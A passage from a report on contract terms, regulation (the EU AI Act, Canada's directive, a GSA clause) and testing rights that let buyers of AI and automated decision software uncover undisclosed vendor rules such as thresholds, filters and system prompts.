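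A contract can give the buyer some of the missing information. The buyer should ask for the complete text that the model received for particular requests, including anything other code added, rather than for "the system prompt." The buyer should be able to choose those requests after they have been made. If the model is available through another interface, the buyer can then give it the same text there and check whether it behaves the same way.

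### European and Canadian rules

The EU's AI Act requires vendors of "high-risk" systems to give deployers instructions for use. High-risk systems include most software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required input data, along with the information a deployer needs to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people.

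A vendor could comply with much of this without listing every threshold. The Act requires a fuller technical file covering the system's general logic and main design choices, but the vendor keeps it for regulators and doesn't have to give it to customers. The Act is also not meant to cover systems based only on rules that people wrote. An application form with an age limit and no learned model would therefore probably fall outside the Act, as it would fall outside New York City's audit law.

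These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Since August 2025, a separate duty has required makers of general-purpose models to document new models for companies that build on them. The vendor of a finished product receives this documentation, so a deployer has to ask the vendor to pass it on.

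Public bodies in the EU can also use voluntary model contract clauses, which the Commission's network of AI buyers updated in March 2025. The clauses turn many of the Act's duties into promises to the buyer and include a right to audit. The buyer can enforce these promises without waiting for a regulator.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is better suited to finding hidden rules. It applies to federal systems that make or help make administrative decisions, and its definition expressly includes rules-based systems. When a department uses proprietary software, it must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government also keeps the right to access and test those versions for an audit, investigation or court case. It may authorise outsiders to do the same, subject to safeguards against disclosure.

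Keeping every version matters because a vendor can delete a rule. If an applicant complains about a refusal from two years ago, the department can in principle run that year's software on the same application.

### Trade secrets

When buyers request this kind of access, vendors often say that their rules are trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft of the GSA clause exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements. If a vendor alone decides what counts as a trade secret, an exemption like this can let it withhold the very rules a buyer is looking for.

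A vendor's objection to disclosure is strongest for rules that stop working once people know them. If a lender's fraud filter flags anyone who applies more than four times from the same device, and this becomes public, fraudsters will stop at four. The objection is much weaker for a résumé screener that rejects people with employment gaps of more than six months. The vendor may have spent years training its model, but the six-month cutoff took no research, and a competitor gains little by learning it.

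A contract can usually give the buyer and an independent reviewer different levels of disclosure. For a fraud filter, the vendor could tell the buyer that the rule exists, which inputs it uses and how many people it rejects each month. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement could see the exact threshold and check whether it depends on age or nationality. The agreement should let the reviewer tell the buyer about any unlisted rule, because its confidentiality terms might otherwise prevent this. The parties should probably also settle early how the reviewer will protect confidential data, since such safeguards considerably slowed the tests by Upstart's monitor.

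A contract can also require escrow, in which the vendor deposits its source code with an independent company that releases it to the buyer if a specified event occurs. In ordinary software contracts, that event is usually the vendor's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the product. A buyer worried about hidden rules needs a different event, such as the vendor's failure to explain a test result within 30 days.

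The deposited code also has to match the product. The reviewer can check this by running a few hundred saved inputs through the deposited copy and comparing the answers with those from the live service. If the service rejects an application that the copy accepts, the deposit may be out of date or missing a filter or setting. This check works best for deterministic products, because products that can give different answers to the same input need repeated runs.

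### Permission to test

Standard licence terms may forbid some of the tests in earlier sections. Software licences often prohibit reverse engineering, and a vendor could argue that using bisection to find a threshold counts as reverse engineering. Terms that require accurate information could rule out testing with invented applicants, and limits on automated use could rule out sending thousands of messages. Some licences also contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish test results. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering database tests drew objections from Oracle in the 1980s.

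Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they varied substantially in strictness. A buyer can't assume that one vendor will allow a test because another does, and a product built on another company's model may come with two sets of terms.

The final GSA clause takes priority over conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button. A private buyer needs to write its own exception. In plain words, it could read:

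> The customer may test the product at any time, in trial and live accounts, with real or invented cases and with automated tools. The customer may look for thresholds, filters and other rules, and may share the results with its advisers, regulators and the people affected. Nothing in the vendor's other terms limits these rights.

The vendor may reasonably want a cap on the number of queries, a ban on attempts to see other customers' data, and a few weeks to respond before the buyer publishes anything. Advance notice of each test is a bad concession because the vendor would then know when to behave well.

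### Questions and promises for each type of rule

Buyers can start from the ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which asks vendors for copies of their documentation and any analyses, such as red-teaming, and for an explanation of why anything is unavailable. That last request is worth copying because it is useful to know that a vendor never tested something. Questions about undisclosed rules, however, need to follow a single case through the product.

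| Place to look | Question | What the vendor should promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | What can reject a case or stop it from reaching the model? | It has listed every such condition, with its threshold |
| Inputs | Does the software shorten, cap, group or replace anything before the model receives it? | The model receives each input unchanged, apart from listed exceptions |
| After the model | What can block or change an output, and what does the user see then? | The log names the rule each time one acts |
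| Conditional rules | Does anything depend on place, date, language, interface or type of account? | Trial and live accounts follow the same rules, apart from listed differences |
| System prompt | What complete text does the model receive with each request? | It will supply that text for any request the buyer chooses |
| Learned behaviour | What restrictions or preferences did anyone train into the model on purpose? | It has disclosed those it knows about and its test results |
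| Customer settings | Which settings can affect a result, and which are on by default? | The buyer can export every setting, its default and its history |

The second row would have covered Perspective's undocumented length limit and Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving institutions. Questions about "AI" or "the model" could have missed both.

The answers should become part of the contract, so that a false one has consequences. The central promise can be short:

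> The vendor has given the customer a complete list of the written conditions that can fix, block or change a result. The product applies no others. The vendor will update the list before any condition changes.

A vendor's lawyer will probably try to add "to the vendor's knowledge." This qualifier is reasonable for behaviour a model learned in training, which the vendor may not know about. It is harder to accept for the vendor's own code, because the vendor can read it and the buyer can't. For another company's component, the vendor can promise to pass on whatever that company has disclosed and to identify what it could not find out.

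The list also needs enough detail for the rules to be tested. "The product may apply quality criteria" would technically disclose almost any rule. Earnest's inventory of knockout rules is a good model for the entries, if each entry also gives the stage at which the rule acts.

Some changes can't wait for advance notice. If users find a way to make a chat product give instructions for a weapon, the vendor should block it immediately. The contract can allow this but require the vendor to give notice within two working days and include a deadline for reviewing the block, since an emergency block can easily become permanent without one.

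The contract should also settle what happens when the buyer finds an unlisted rule. A buyer that depends on the product may be reluctant to terminate, and the final GSA clause caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. A smaller remedy may be more useful day to day. The vendor would have to switch off the rule on request and list all the cases it had affected, so that the buyer could reconsider them.

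A mid-sized employer won't have GSA's bargaining power, and even GSA gave up several demands. If a vendor will agree to only two terms, the buyer should probably choose the list of rules and the right to test the live service. The list can include rules that nobody would have thought to test for, and testing lets the buyer check the list rather than rely on the vendor's honesty.

### Does a duty to disclose expose hidden rules?

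Because Volkswagen had a legal duty to disclose its emissions software, regulators who found an undeclared device did not also have to prove that it was unreasonable. The duty didn't expose the hidden rule, but it made the violation easier to prove once regulators had found it. A warranty could help a buyer in the same way. An employer that finds a cut-off at six months would only have to show that it exists and is missing from the list.

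Upstart is a more encouraging example, although it was answering senators, to whom it had no contractual duty. It told them how it grouped colleges after they asked specifically about a factor that a test had already revealed. A general request for information about the model might have produced a much less useful answer.

The GSA clause is too new to provide much evidence. Contracting officers did not have to use it until 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing programme on 6 November.
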